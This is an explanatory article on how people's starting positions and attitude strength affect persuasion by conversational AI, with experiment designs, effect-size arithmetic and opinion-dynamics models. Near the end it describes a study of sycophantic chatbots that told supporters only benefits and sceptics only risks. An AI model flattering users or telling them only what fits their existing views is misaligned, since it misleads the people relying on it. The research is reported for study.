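# Can conversational AI change strongly held attitudes? How a person's starting position affects persuasion

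## What is a strongly held attitude, and how do researchers measure persuasion by a chatbot?

Conversational AI is software that converses in ordinary language. The best-known examples, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it. Since about 2022, researchers have been testing whether these models can persuade people on subjects as varied as vaccination, carbon taxes and the price of phone plans. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) surveys this work and defines persuasion as any deliberate attempt to change what people think or do in a direction chosen beforehand.

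Psychologists long assumed that nearly every persuasion technique works better on weak attitudes than on strong ones. According to *Attitude Strength* (Petty, Siev and Briñol, 2023), this assumption led many researchers to avoid topics such as abortion, on which participants were likely to have strong views. As a result, few older studies examine the attitudes that campaigners would most like to change. Chatbot experiments have begun to fill this gap, but interpreting them requires care about what "strong" means and what the experiments measure.

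### Attitude, belief and strength

An attitude is a person's overall evaluation of something, such as how far she favours or opposes a policy, a candidate or a group. A belief is how likely she thinks a factual claim is to be true. Someone can believe that a vaccine is safe and still oppose making it compulsory. Beliefs often support attitudes, but one can change without the other. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment by Karakaş and Jaeger in which a conversation with a chatbot weakened people's belief that eating meat is necessary or natural but did not change their view that it is nice or normal.

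Researchers commonly measure both attitudes and persuasion on a scale from 0 to 100. A person's starting position is the answer she gives before the conversation, and its extremity is its distance from the midpoint of 50. Starting positions of 5 and 95 are equally extreme because both are 45 points from the midpoint. A starting position of 55 has an extremity of 5.

In 1995, Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty defined strong attitudes by their consequences, as attitudes that are "durable and impactful". A durable attitude persists over time and resists attempts to change it, and an impactful one influences a person's behavior, judgments and handling of new information. Petty and colleagues report that this definition has won considerable acceptance.

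If resistance to change is part of what "strong" means, then "strong attitudes resist persuasion" is true by definition, and no experiment could refute it. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring features that might make an attitude strong before anyone tries to change it, then checking whether people who score high on those features change their attitudes less. These features include certainty, which is how sure a person is of her view, and importance, which is how much she cares about the matter. Researchers added moral conviction to the list after 1995. It is how far the view rests on her sense of right and wrong. Petty and colleagues cite evidence that attitudes with a moral basis tend to resist change more than attitudes with a practical one.

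Researchers have proposed several ways of grouping these features but have not agreed on one, so Petty and colleagues stand by the 1995 conclusion that the features are best treated as distinct. Even if a study finds that people who are certain of their attitudes do not resist persuasion, people with moral convictions may still resist it.

The 1995 work also counted extremity as one of these features. In persuasion research, it is practical to treat extremity separately because researchers measure it on the same scale they later use to measure change. A person who starts at 98 out of 100 can move only two more points in that direction, a ceiling effect that certainty and importance don't create.

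A person can hold a moderate attitude more strongly than someone else holds an extreme one. For example, two invented people, Joan and Peter, rate the statement "The city should close its centre to private cars." Joan answers 95. She read an article in favour last week and found it convincing, but she lives in a village, seldom goes into the city and would not be surprised if the article had left something out. Peter answers 55. He has sat on a residents' transport committee for six years, knows the traffic counts, and has concluded that closing some streets would help and closing others would do harm. He is sure of this and has argued for it at many meetings.

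| | Starting position | Extremity | Certainty | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | 95 | 45 | low | low |
| Peter | 55 | 5 | high | high |

Joan's attitude may well be the easier of the two to change, in either direction, even though a researcher who had only the two ratings would think she was the more committed.

A laboratory experiment by Barden and Petty, which Petty and colleagues summarise, also shows this separation. Students read strong arguments for a new university internet policy and then took a quiz on what they had read. The experimenters made the quiz either very easy or very hard, and told students that their score reflected how much they had thought about the message. The quiz did not affect how far students favoured the policy, but those who believed they had thought hard were more certain of their attitude and more willing to act on it. Certainty can therefore change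 while the rating on the scale stays the same, and a study that records only the rating would miss the change.

On an attitude scale, a score of 95 means strong support but does not show how sure the person is. On a belief scale that runs from "definitely false" through "uncertain" to "definitely true", a score of 95 means that the person is nearly sure. Because extreme scores on a belief scale partly measure certainty, a result about people with extreme beliefs does not necessarily apply to people with extreme attitudes.

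### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from variants of one design. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of experiments that used it, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the experiments on political attitudes, each participant first rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on three 0–100 questions, which the researchers averaged. Software then randomly assigned the participant to a partner who argued for the position or to a control conversation with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes and six exchanges. Afterwards, the participant answered the same three questions.

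Many versions also ask people to give their reasons. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked participants to describe, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they thought supported it. An AI model condensed each description into one statement, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers gave the chatbot the rating and the reasons so that it could respond to the person's own evidence rather than a generic version of the theory. After three rounds of conversation, participants rated the statement again. They also rated how important the theory was to their view of the world, so the study measured attitude strength separately from belief.

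With enough participants, random assignment makes the two groups nearly alike in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, including things that nobody measured. If they differ after the conversation, the arguing is the likely cause. The control conversation is needed because ratings drift between measurements even when nobody has argued with the participants. People reconsider, or place the slider slightly differently, and extreme answers in particular tend to be less extreme the second time (regression to the mean). A study that only compared ratings before and after the conversation would attribute all of this drift to the chatbot. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, belief fell by about 3 percent in the control group, against 19 percent in the group that the chatbot argued with.

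Randomisation protects the comparison only as long as people stay in the study. If the participants who most resent being argued with leave partway through, the chatbot will look more persuasive than it is. Losing them is especially damaging to a study of strongly held views. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, only 3.5 to 5 percent of matched participants left before giving a final rating, and the result of the main comparison between AI and human persuaders held even under pessimistic assumptions about those who left.

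Researchers differ in what they tell participants. Costello and colleagues told participants they were talking to an AI, whereas participants in the 2026 experiments were not told whether they were talking to a machine or a person. In a set of election experiments summarised by Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the same effects would appear in a real campaign. All of these participants had also agreed to have a conversation, which people with settled views have little reason to do outside a study.

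### Computing the persuasive effect

The persuasive effect is the average difference in attitude after the conversation between people the chatbot argued with and people in the control group. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this definition across 707 political issues and almost 77,000 participants.

Suppose 2,000 people rate the statement about closing the city centre to cars, and their average is 60. A chatbot then argues against the closure with half of them, while the other half, the control group, chat about something unrelated. Afterwards the first group averages 47 and the control group 59. The persuasive effect is 59 − 47 = 12 points. The first group's average fell by 13 points, but one of those points is excluded because the control group's average also fell by one point without the chatbot's argument.

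Scales differ between studies, and a shift of one point means far more on a scale from 1 to 7 than on one from 0 to 100. To compare them, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average. If the standard deviation in the example is 30 points, then

d = 12 / 30 = 0.4

The symbol *d* stands for Cohen's d, which expresses an effect in standard deviations. Hedges' *g*, which appears in many meta-analyses, is the same measure, slightly corrected for small samples. If ratings followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.4 would mean that the average person in the treatment group scored higher than about two-thirds of the control group.

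Researchers usually estimate the persuasive effect with a regression, an equation that predicts each person's final rating. Hackenburg and colleagues based the prediction on the person's starting rating, the issue, the number of conversations the person had already had and the person's group, and allowed for differences between individual persuaders and participants. The coefficient on the group is the estimated persuasive effect. Including the starting rating corrects for chance differences between the groups and makes the estimate more precise.

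Standard deviations can mislead when the question is about people at the extremes. The ratings of people selected for similar views have a narrow spread, and dividing a shift by a smaller spread gives a larger effect. If the chatbot in the example had talked only to people who started above 80, and their ratings spread by 15 points instead of 30, the same shift of 12 points would come out as 0.8. This probably explains why an effect of 12.3 points corresponds to a *d* of 0.79 in the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, who excluded everyone below the midpoint of the belief scale. The choice of unit can even reverse a ranking. Their chatbot reduced belief in theories about the COVID-19 pandemic by 11.8 points and in theories about fraud in the 2020 US election by 10.6 points, but in standard deviations the effect was larger for the election theories, at 0.82 compared with 0.73.

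Those figures serve here to illustrate the arithmetic, but *Science*, which published the study, has since issued an expression of concern about it. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the study's authors learned of reporting inconsistencies and of problems with the public dataset that made some of the values hard to reproduce.

An average effect of 12 points could also mean that everyone shifted by 12, or that half the participants shifted by 20 and the other half, who started with extreme positions, shifted by only 4. To find the effect by starting position, researchers compare the two randomly assigned groups separately within each band of the starting scale. This is legitimate because participants gave their starting ratings before they were randomly assigned, so each band contains a small randomised experiment. However, the estimates for each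 band are less precise because they are based on fewer people. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error on the overall effect is about 2.6 points either way. If only a tenth of them hold extreme views, the margin for that tenth is about 8 points, and researchers can easily miss a real difference between people with extreme and moderate views.

### AI compared with human persuaders

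Some studies replace the neutral control with a human persuader, so the effect size measures how much more persuasive the AI is than a person. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the comparisons of this kind found up to May 2025. Seven studies met the criteria, with 17,422 participants and 12 estimates. The combined evidence showed no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. The pooled estimate was *g* = 0.02 in favour of AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a scale with a standard deviation of 30, an effect of 0.02 is a little over half a point.

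The meta-analysis records only the difference between AI and human persuasion, so its result can be near zero even when both persuade many people. One of its seven studies tested propaganda articles written by GPT-3, an early language model. Noels and colleagues report that in this study, about 24 percent of people who read no article agreed with an article's main claim, compared with 44 percent of those who read the AI version and 47 percent of those who read the human original.

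The average of 0.02 also combines very different experiments. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that about three quarters of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Seven of the 12 estimates came from single written messages rather than conversations, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two estimates were based on how effective readers judged a message to be, not on attitude change. When Hölbling and colleagues considered model, format and topic together, conversations produced much higher estimates than single messages, but they warned that 12 data points are too few for this analysis. They did not examine participants' starting positions.

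A similar meta-analysis in 2026 gave a higher figure. Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSynthesis*, built a system of AI agents that carries out meta-analyses by itself, and tested it on nearly the same question. It pooled 20 estimates from eight studies and found *g* = 0.14 in favour of AI, with an interval that excludes zero. This is weak evidence of a change over time, because the system's instructions allowed control messages other than human ones, and one of the eight studies measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages persuaded them.

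Newer experiments have made both averages outdated. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested much more capable models, entirely in conversation. The AI was more persuasive than every group of people they tested, including championship debaters.

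## What do theories of persuasion predict for people who start at the extremes?

We can't tell from an average effect whether a person who starts at 95 moves as far as a person who starts at 60. Psychologists and mathematicians proposed rules for this decades before chatbots existed. Some rules predict that the people furthest from a message change most, while others predict that those people hardly change or even become more opposed. Researchers call becoming more opposed backlash or a boomerang effect.

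To compare the theories, we can imagine a chatbot that argues for position 0 on a scale from 0 to 100, once with a person who starts at 60 and once with a person who starts at 95. The discrepancy is the distance between a person's starting position and the position of the message, so it is 60 points for the first person and 95 for the second. Discrepancy is different from extremity, because someone who starts at 5 is as extreme as someone who starts at 95 but has a discrepancy of only 5 points.

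### Movement in proportion to distance

The simplest rule makes the new attitude a weighted average of the old one and the position of the message:

change = w × (message position − starting position)

The weight *w*, which lies between 0 and 1, is how much the message influences this person. If *w* is 0.2, the person at 60 moves 12 points, to 48, and the person at 95 moves 19 points, to 76. *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023), a survey of formulas for simulating opinion change, connects the rule with information integration theory, which the psychologist Norman Anderson set out in 1971. Under this rule, a person always ends up somewhere between her old position and the message's, so an argument may fail to move her but can't push her further away.

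The person at 95 moves further only because both people give the message the same weight, *w*. If people with extreme attitudes give it a weight of 0.12 instead, the person at 95 moves about 11 points, slightly less than the person at 60. An averaging theory can therefore fit either result if the weight is free to vary. It makes a definite prediction only with an independent explanation of what determines the weight.

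The political scientists Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, offer such an account. They start from Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, and apply it to a voter who is trying to judge how honest a politician is. The voter has a best guess and some uncertainty around it, which they represent as a bell curve. The news about the politician is also uncertain, because rumours are less reliable than a thorough investigation. Bayes' rule then gives

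new estimate = old estimate + (news − old estimate) × σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ₁²)

where σ₀ is the voter's uncertainty about her own guess and σ₁ is the uncertainty of the news, both in standard deviations. The fraction at the end is the weight *w*. If the voter's uncertainty is 10 points and that of the news is 20, the weight is 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2.

In this formula, a person's certainty lowers the weight they give a message, but the extremity of their position doesn't affect it. Take Joan and Peter, the two invented people from the previous section. Joan rates closing the city centre to cars at 95 but is unsure, so her uncertainty might be 20 points. Peter rates it at 55 and is very sure, with an uncertainty of perhaps 5. If both receive a message at position 0 with an uncertainty of 20, Joan gives it a weight of 0.5 and moves about 47 points, while Peter gives it a weight of about 0.06 and moves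 about 3. These figures indicate only the direction of the difference, because Gerber and Green intended the formula for beliefs about facts, which they kept separate from preferences, and a rating of a policy mixes the two.

The formula also implies that each message makes a person a little more certain, so a voter who gave the first report a weight of one fifth would give a second, equally reliable report a weight of one sixth.

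### A first opinion that keeps its pull

Plain averaging has an odd consequence when a conversation runs for several rounds. With a constant weight of 0.2, the person at 60 goes to 48, then to 38, then to 31, and after enough rounds she agrees with the chatbot completely. In the 1990s Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed a rule that avoids this. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) gives it in a form that applies to one member of a group, person *i*:

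xᵢ(k+1) = λᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(k) + (1 − λᵢ) × xᵢ(0)

Here xᵢ(k) is her opinion after round *k*, and xᵢ(0) is her starting opinion. The weights wᵢⱼ, which add up to 1, measure how much she listens to each member of the group, including herself. The number λᵢ is her susceptibility. If it is 1, she averages everyone's current opinions and her starting opinion no longer matters. If it is 0, her opinion never changes. For values in between, her starting opinion is part of the calculation in every round.

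In the running example, suppose the person has a susceptibility of 0.8, gives her own current opinion a weight of 0.75 and gives the chatbot, which stays at 0, a weight of 0.25. The rule becomes

x(k+1) = 0.6 × x(k) + 0.2 × x(0)

She moves from 60 to 48, then to about 41, then to 36. She stops at 30, half her starting position, where the left side equals x(k). The person at 95 moves to 76, then 65, then 58, and stops at 47.5. In the first round they move 12 and 19 points, the same as under averaging with a weight of 0.2, so researchers cannot tell the two models apart with a single-message experiment.

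For a whole group, the resting point is

x(∞) = (I − ΛW)⁻¹ (I − Λ) x(0)

where W is the table of all the weights, Λ is a table with the susceptibilities on its diagonal, and I is the identity matrix. According to *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), the group settles at this point if at least one member keeps some attachment to her first opinion and influence can travel, directly or through others, from any member to any other. Every final opinion is then a weighted average of the first opinions.

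The model has more experimental support than most similar models. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) notes that experiments with small and medium-sized groups have supported it. However, the members of those groups influenced one another, which is different from talking to a chatbot instructed to argue for one position.

*Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes the first opinion as innate, private and fixed, and the opinion that changes as the one the person expresses. If so, a rating taken straight after a chat could fall by 20 points while the private opinion stayed the same. The arithmetic also implies that the change fades. If the chatbot stops talking and the person at 30 is then influenced only by her own opinions, her first opinion pulls her back to 36, then to 41, and eventually to 60. The change would last only if the conversation changed her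 first opinion.

In the model, susceptibility is separate from starting position, so being at an extreme does not in itself make a person more stubborn. Someone who starts at 95 moves less than someone who starts at 60 only if her susceptibility is much lower.

### Beliefs as odds

The models above treat a ten-point change as the same size anywhere on the scale. This fits belief scales poorly, because a rating can stand for the probability that a claim is true, and moving from 99 to 89 percent takes much more evidence than moving from 55 to 45 percent.

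Bayes' rule for a claim that is either true or false is easiest to apply in odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a chatbot presents evidence that is three times as likely if a claim is false as if it is true. Someone who thinks the claim is 60 percent likely to be true has odds of 1.5. Dividing by three gives odds of 0.5, or 33 percent, so she moves about 27 points. Someone who starts at 95 percent has odds of 19, which fall to 6.3, or 86 percent, so he moves about 9 points, although both people treated the evidence the same way. Evidence of this strength moves people most if they start at about 63 percent.

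Gerber and Green's formula also comes from Bayes' rule, but it predicts more movement for the person further from the evidence. The predictions differ because Gerber and Green's voter is estimating a quantity, the politician's honesty, and she can hold an extreme estimate while being very unsure of it. Someone who gives a true-or-false claim a probability of 95 percent is already nearly certain.

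Moving a person from 60 to the midpoint takes evidence that is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. That ratio rises to 19 for a person who starts at 95 and to 99 for one who starts at 99. Several independent pieces of evidence can reach these ratios together, because their individual ratios multiply. Three pieces with a ratio of 3 each take the person at 95 down to 86, then 68, then 41. These steps grow from 9 points to 18 to 27, whereas under averaging each step is smaller than the one before. Researchers could test for this pattern by measuring belief after every round. Each piece of evidence has to be new, though, because a chatbot that repeats one argument in three versions has supplied only one piece.

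### Acceptance, rejection and the boomerang

According to social judgment theory, which Muzafer Sherif, Carl Hovland and their colleagues developed in the 1950s and 1960s, a message can push people further from the position it argues for. Sherif, Taub and Hovland give the example of a man who expects the peaceful use of atomic power in five years in *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments*. If he is told that experts think it will take at least ten, he may raise his estimate to six or seven. An averaging rule that gives the experts' figure of ten a weight of 0.2 to 0.4 would produce the same result. Under other conditions, they write, a person rejects the new position and becomes more entrenched in his own.

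Their explanation begins with how people judge a message before deciding whether to agree with it. In *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes*, Sherif argues that a person's own stand is the main anchor for judging all other positions on an issue. Her latitude of acceptance contains the position she likes best and the others she can tolerate. Her latitude of rejection contains the positions she finds objectionable, which are further from her own. She may be noncommittal about the rest. Two people with the same favourite position can differ a good deal in which other positions they tolerate, and a single rating on a scale doesn't show this difference.

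In the month before the 1956 US presidential election, Sherif's team measured these latitudes in 406 people at three universities in the Southwest, some of them campaign workers for the two parties. They read nine statements, ranging from one calling a Republican victory absolutely essential to one saying the same of a Democratic victory. They marked the statement they found most acceptable, any others they could accept, the one they found most objectionable, and any others they objected to. People at either end of the range rejected more statements than people in the middle did. Most of them also rejected more statements than they accepted, while moderates showed no marked tendency to do so.

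Strong views also changed how people sorted statements that took no clear side. In an earlier experiment, 300 students, about a third of them Black, sorted 114 statements about the social position of Black Americans into as many piles as they liked. Students with strong attitudes tended to use few piles and to put a disproportionate number of statements, mostly neutral ones, in the pile furthest from their own view.

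Sherif derives two effects from this. If a message falls within or close to a person's latitude of acceptance, she tends to see it as closer to her own position than it is (assimilation), and it is more likely to influence her. If it falls well outside, she sees it as further away than it is (contrast), becomes irritated and may harden her view. The evidence for this hardening was thin. Sherif wrote only that he and his colleagues "suspect" that contrast helps to explain boomerang effects, and the election study, as he reports it, measured which positions people rejected, not how their attitudes changed.

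Hovland, O. J. Harvey and Sherif used messages in their 1957 study of prohibition, then a live issue in Oklahoma. Sherif reports that a message arguing for a position near the middle looked different to moderates, who had wide latitudes of acceptance, than to people with extreme views, whose latitudes were narrow. One listener could therefore hear a reasonable compromise while another heard the opposing side's case.

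The theory comes without an equation, but it implies that change first grows with discrepancy and then shrinks once the message enters the latitude of rejection. A simple formula with that shape, for a discrepancy *d*, is

change = 0.3 × d × (1 − d/100)

A message at 0 moves the person at 60 by 0.3 × 60 × 0.4, or about 7 points, and the person at 95 by 0.3 × 95 × 0.05, or about 1. The 0.3 is arbitrary, and this version leaves out the boomerang effect. Change is greatest, at 7.5 points, when the discrepancy is 50, so a message at 45 would move the person at 95 about five times as far as a message at 0. Averaging predicts the reverse. With a weight of 0.2, the message at 45 moves her 10 points and the message at 0 moves her 19. Giving people at the same starting position messages at different positions is therefore a cleaner test than comparing people at 60 with people at 95, who may differ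 in many other ways.

Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith (1963) found that the effect of a message's distance from a person's own position could depend on who was speaking. *Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change* draws on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find inconsistency between their thoughts uncomfortable and try to reduce it. A person who disagrees with a respected expert can reduce the discomfort by changing her mind. If the source is less credible, she can dismiss it instead, and this becomes more tempting the further its position is from hers. With a moderately credible source, opinion change did rise and then fall as the distance between the two positions grew.

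Bochner and Insko suspected in 1966 that the messages in earlier studies had never been far enough from people's own views to make them discount a highly credible source. They used recommendations about sleep that ranged from eight hours a night to none, and predicted that persuasion would eventually fall as the recommendations became more extreme, whether the source had high or low credibility. If credibility works this way, the same chatbot could move a person who starts at 95 a long way if she regards it as an authority, but very little if she thinks of it as a machine that makes things up.

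In some of the early experiments that Kiesler, Collins and Miller listed in 1969, attitude change kept growing with discrepancy, and in others it peaked at a moderate discrepancy. Sherif, who refers to this list in *On the Relevance of Social Psychology*, attributes the conflict to differences in how much the topic mattered to participants, who the communicator was and how many response options people had. This explanation may well be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a steady rise can always mean that the message had not yet reached the latitude of rejection. A fair test requires measuring each person's latitudes beforehand and using them to predict whose attitudes will change.

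The evidence for involvement is more consistent than the evidence for distance. *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action*, a later paper in the same tradition, found that people who scored higher on indicators of involvement changed their attitudes less after short messages. The evidence for the boomerang is weaker. Even *Social Judgment Theory Based Model On Opinion Formation, Polarization And Evolution* (2013), a simulation of the theory in which the boomerang is a central feature, treats it as generally smaller than assimilation. *Is there negative social influence?* (2014) tested for it directly in experiments where people learned of others' opinions. Participants who shifted away from another person's view had, on average, started closer to it, whereas contrast predicts that they would have started further away.

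### Motivated reasoning

Social judgment theory concerns how people place a message relative to their own position, while theories of motivated reasoning concern how they evaluate its arguments. In their classic paper, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) argue that people with strong opinions take evidence for their side at face value and examine evidence against it critically. Two opposing groups who read the same mixed evidence may therefore move further apart, an effect called attitude polarization.

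Researchers selected 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of capital punishment from 151 Stanford undergraduates. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. Students rated how convincing each study was on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the first study 1.4 and the second −1.8, while opponents gave them −2.1 and 0.1. After reading both studies along with criticisms and replies, supporters reported becoming 1.5 points more favourable to capital punishment, and opponents 1.7 points less.

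Supporters and opponents had begun to diverge before they read any details. After reading only a short statement of a study's result, both groups reported moving towards that result, but each moved further when it agreed with the result. After the study that found deterrence, supporters reported moving 1.3 points towards capital punishment and opponents 0.4. After the contrary study, supporters reported moving 0.7 points away from it and opponents 0.9. Across both results, supporters reported becoming 0.6 points more favourable and opponents 0.5 points less favourable. This gap roughly tripled once students had read the methods and criticisms, which seem to have given them something to find fault with. By then, each group reported moving towards its own side even after the study that contradicted its view.

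Lord and colleagues asked students how much their attitudes had changed instead of comparing ratings before and after, so it is doubtful that anyone's attitude polarized. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people and obtained very similar ratings of the two studies. They report that no replication that compared ratings before and after has found the two groups polarizing. Their main objection is that the original experiment had no control group, since every student read the same mixture of evidence. When they randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for each side, supporters and opponents both updated in the direction of the evidence. They also point out that a person can think a study is weak and still move slightly toward its conclusion.

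Other researchers found polarization under narrower conditions. In four studies by Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), self-reported polarization was generally stronger among people with extreme attitudes. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao found that people did move from a moderate position to a more extreme one, but infrequently. They distinguished this shift from that of people who began neutral and formed a view.

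Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, suspected that earlier experiments had used arguments too dull to provoke people. In their theory, a political topic triggers a feeling of like or dislike before a person has consciously thought about it, and this feeling motivates her to defend her view. This can happen without her noticing, even when she is trying hard to be fair. They expected this bias to be greatest in people with strong attitudes, who are more motivated to defend their views, and in people who know a lot about politics, who can produce more counterarguments.

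Two experiments, with 126 and 136 students, used real arguments from interest groups and parties about gun control and affirmative action. In one task, students chose 8 of 16 hidden arguments, knowing only which organisation each came from. In the other, they rated the strength of four arguments for and four against. All were asked to be even-handed, but politically knowledgeable students took 70 to 75 percent of their chosen arguments from their own side. Students also rated opposing arguments as weaker, spent longer reading them and, when asked to list their thoughts, mostly wrote objections. Students with little knowledge or weak attitudes showed much less bias in their ratings, and often none.

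Taber and Lodge tested for polarization by predicting each student's final attitude from her first one. A slope of 1 means that attitudes stayed the same on average, and a slope above 1 means that they moved towards the extremes. For students who rated arguments about affirmative action, the slope was 1.30 among those with strong attitudes and 1.02 among those with weak ones. Regression to the mean would push the slope below 1, which makes 1.30 stronger evidence of polarization. But every student read arguments, so there was no control group, and thinking about the issue without reading them might have had the same effect.

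Attitude strength and extremity were only weakly correlated in these data (at most 0.20). The theory's prediction therefore applies more to people like Peter, who are sure of their view, than to everyone who answers 95. Taber and Lodge expect people to polarize when the evidence is balanced, and even when most of the arguments are counter-attitudinal (opposed to the view they already hold), until a tipping point at which the evidence persuades them.

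A person who only discounts unwelcome evidence still moves towards it, but by less. Gerber and Green represent selective perception by multiplying unwelcome evidence by a number α below 1, so that the person reads it as closer to neutral than it is. With neutral at 50 and α at 0.4, the person reads the chatbot's message at 0 as if it were at 30. Averaging with a weight of 0.2 then moves the person at 60 by 6 points instead of 12, and the person at 95 by 13 instead of 19. Either of them would move away from the chatbot only if they came up with counterarguments that outweighed what they had read.

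In this model, discounting can make mixed evidence polarize people, but only moderates. Suppose the people at 60 and 95 also read an equally strong message at 100 and take it at face value. The two messages together then have the same effect as one at 65, so the person at 60 moves up to 61 and the person at 95 moves down to 89. *Measuring processing biases in balanced argument experiments* analyses a similar case, in which hearing both sides moderates people's attitudes but filtering what they hear polarizes them. In that paper's model, attitudes switch sharply from moderation to polarization as the filtering gets stronger.

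### Is the bias irrational?

Gerber and Green disagree with the many readers who took these experiments as proof that people with strong views do not respond rationally to evidence. A Bayesian may reasonably find a source less credible if it contradicts what she has good grounds to believe, and Democrats and Republicans may judge a policy by different standards. Evidence against Bayesian learning would have to show that two people who are equally uncertain beforehand, and who trust the source equally, respond differently to the same news.

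Taber and Lodge acknowledge that an attitude based on years of thought may deserve more trust than a new claim from a political opponent. They still think it is hard to defend avoiding contrary information, or people's attitudes moving in opposite directions after they read the same arguments.

Benoît and Dubra (2019) show in *Apparent Bias* that unbiased people on opposite sides of an issue can each become more convinced of their own view after reading the same evidence. Their example is a 1991 experiment by Plous, in which supporters and opponents of nuclear deterrence read about a false alarm that briefly put US forces on heightened alert before officials caught the mistake. Afterwards, supporters were more convinced that deterrence was safe, and opponents were more convinced that it was dangerous. The incident supports both views, because the warning system failed but the safeguards worked.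 It should reassure people who think safeguards matter most and alarm those who think the warning system matters most.

That explains why two people might diverge, but not why supporters as a group move one way and opponents the other. Benoît and Dubra argue that this happens because most of the participants already knew about the incident. People who think that safeguards matter most had probably become supporters because they found such incidents reassuring, so another description of the same kind reassured them further. Like theories of bias, their model predicts that groups with strong opinions will polarize most. But it also predicts, as those theories do not, that unfamiliar kinds of evidence will cause no polarization, because people's reactions to such evidence should be unrelated to their starting positions. A chatbot that presents facts that are new to a person should therefore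 cause less polarization than one that repeats familiar facts.

The table sets out what each theory implies for the two people in the example and for some changes that an experimenter could make.

| Theory | Movement from 60 and from 95, message at 0 | A milder message for the person at 95 | Further rounds of argument | Can people move away from the message? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted averaging, w = 0.2 | 12 and 19 points | Moves her less | Steps shrink until she reaches the message | No |
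| Friedkin–Johnsen | 12 and 19 points in the first round, 30 and 47.5 in the end | Moves her less | Steps shrink and stop short of the message; she drifts back afterwards | No |
| Bayesian updating in odds | 27 and 9 points | No difference if the evidence is the same | At 95, steps grow at first if each round brings new evidence | Only if they read the evidence as supporting their view |
| Social judgment theory | About 7 and 1 points with the illustrative formula | Moves her more | No definite prediction | Yes, if the message is far outside what they accept |
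| Motivated reasoning | Depends on strength of attitude and political knowledge more than on starting position | No definite prediction | Resistance up to a tipping point, then persuasion | Yes, before the tipping point |

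## When does a small shift at the extremes show resistance?

A researcher could test which theory is right by sorting people by their first rating and comparing how much each group changed. But this method can make open-minded people look stubborn and show large changes in people nobody argued with.

### A study of self-driving cars

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to think. To learn how it affects trust, Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people in the United States discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two of the chatbots adapted to users' stated opinions, telling supporters only about the benefits and sceptics only about the risks. The other two gave both sides throughout. In each pair, one chatbot was complimentary and the other was neutral in tone. Conversations averaged about six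 minutes, and none of the chatbots was instructed to persuade.

Participants rated self-driving cars before and after the conversation on four seven-point scales, such as harmful to beneficial. The average rating did not change significantly. People who began at 1 or 7 changed the least, keeping their rating or adjusting it slightly. Sun and Wang interpreted this as anchoring, meaning that a person's first position keeps later ones close to it.

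The unchanged average is weak evidence that nobody's attitude changed. An adaptive chatbot could make supporters more favourable and sceptics less favourable, and the two changes would cancel out in the average.

Attitudes at 1 and 7 could stay stable without any resistance, because about half of the people who held them talked to a chatbot that agreed with them. With a supporter at 7, an adaptive chatbot in effect argues for 7. The discrepancy between their positions is zero, so even a weighted-averaging rule predicts no movement, however open-minded the supporter is. Only the balanced chatbots, whose position was roughly 4, gave her a reason to move. If she gave that position a weight of 0.1, she would move 0.3 points, about as much as lowering one of her four ratings by one step.

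### Ceilings and floors

A supporter at 7 might also have become more enthusiastic without her rating changing. Sun and Wang tried to measure such strengthening by counting people whose attitudes were "reinforced", but they included everyone whose rating stayed the same, so someone who started and ended at 7 counted even if she ignored the chatbot. By this count, the adaptive chatbots reinforced 68 and 73 percent of people and the balanced ones 57 and 60 percent. But the average change was slightly smaller with the adaptive chatbots (0.34 and 0.40 points) than with the balanced ones (0.45 for both), so the adaptive chatbots' higher rates may largely reflect people whose ratings didn't change.

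Ceilings can also hide movement back toward the middle. Suppose someone answers 7, the highest option, but would have answered 9 on a longer scale. If a chatbot brings her down to 7.5, she still answers 7. Medical researchers have a rule of thumb for spotting this problem. *A Thai version of the Michigan hand questionnaire (Thai MHQ)* treats a scale as having a ceiling or floor effect if more than 15 percent of people give the highest or lowest possible score.

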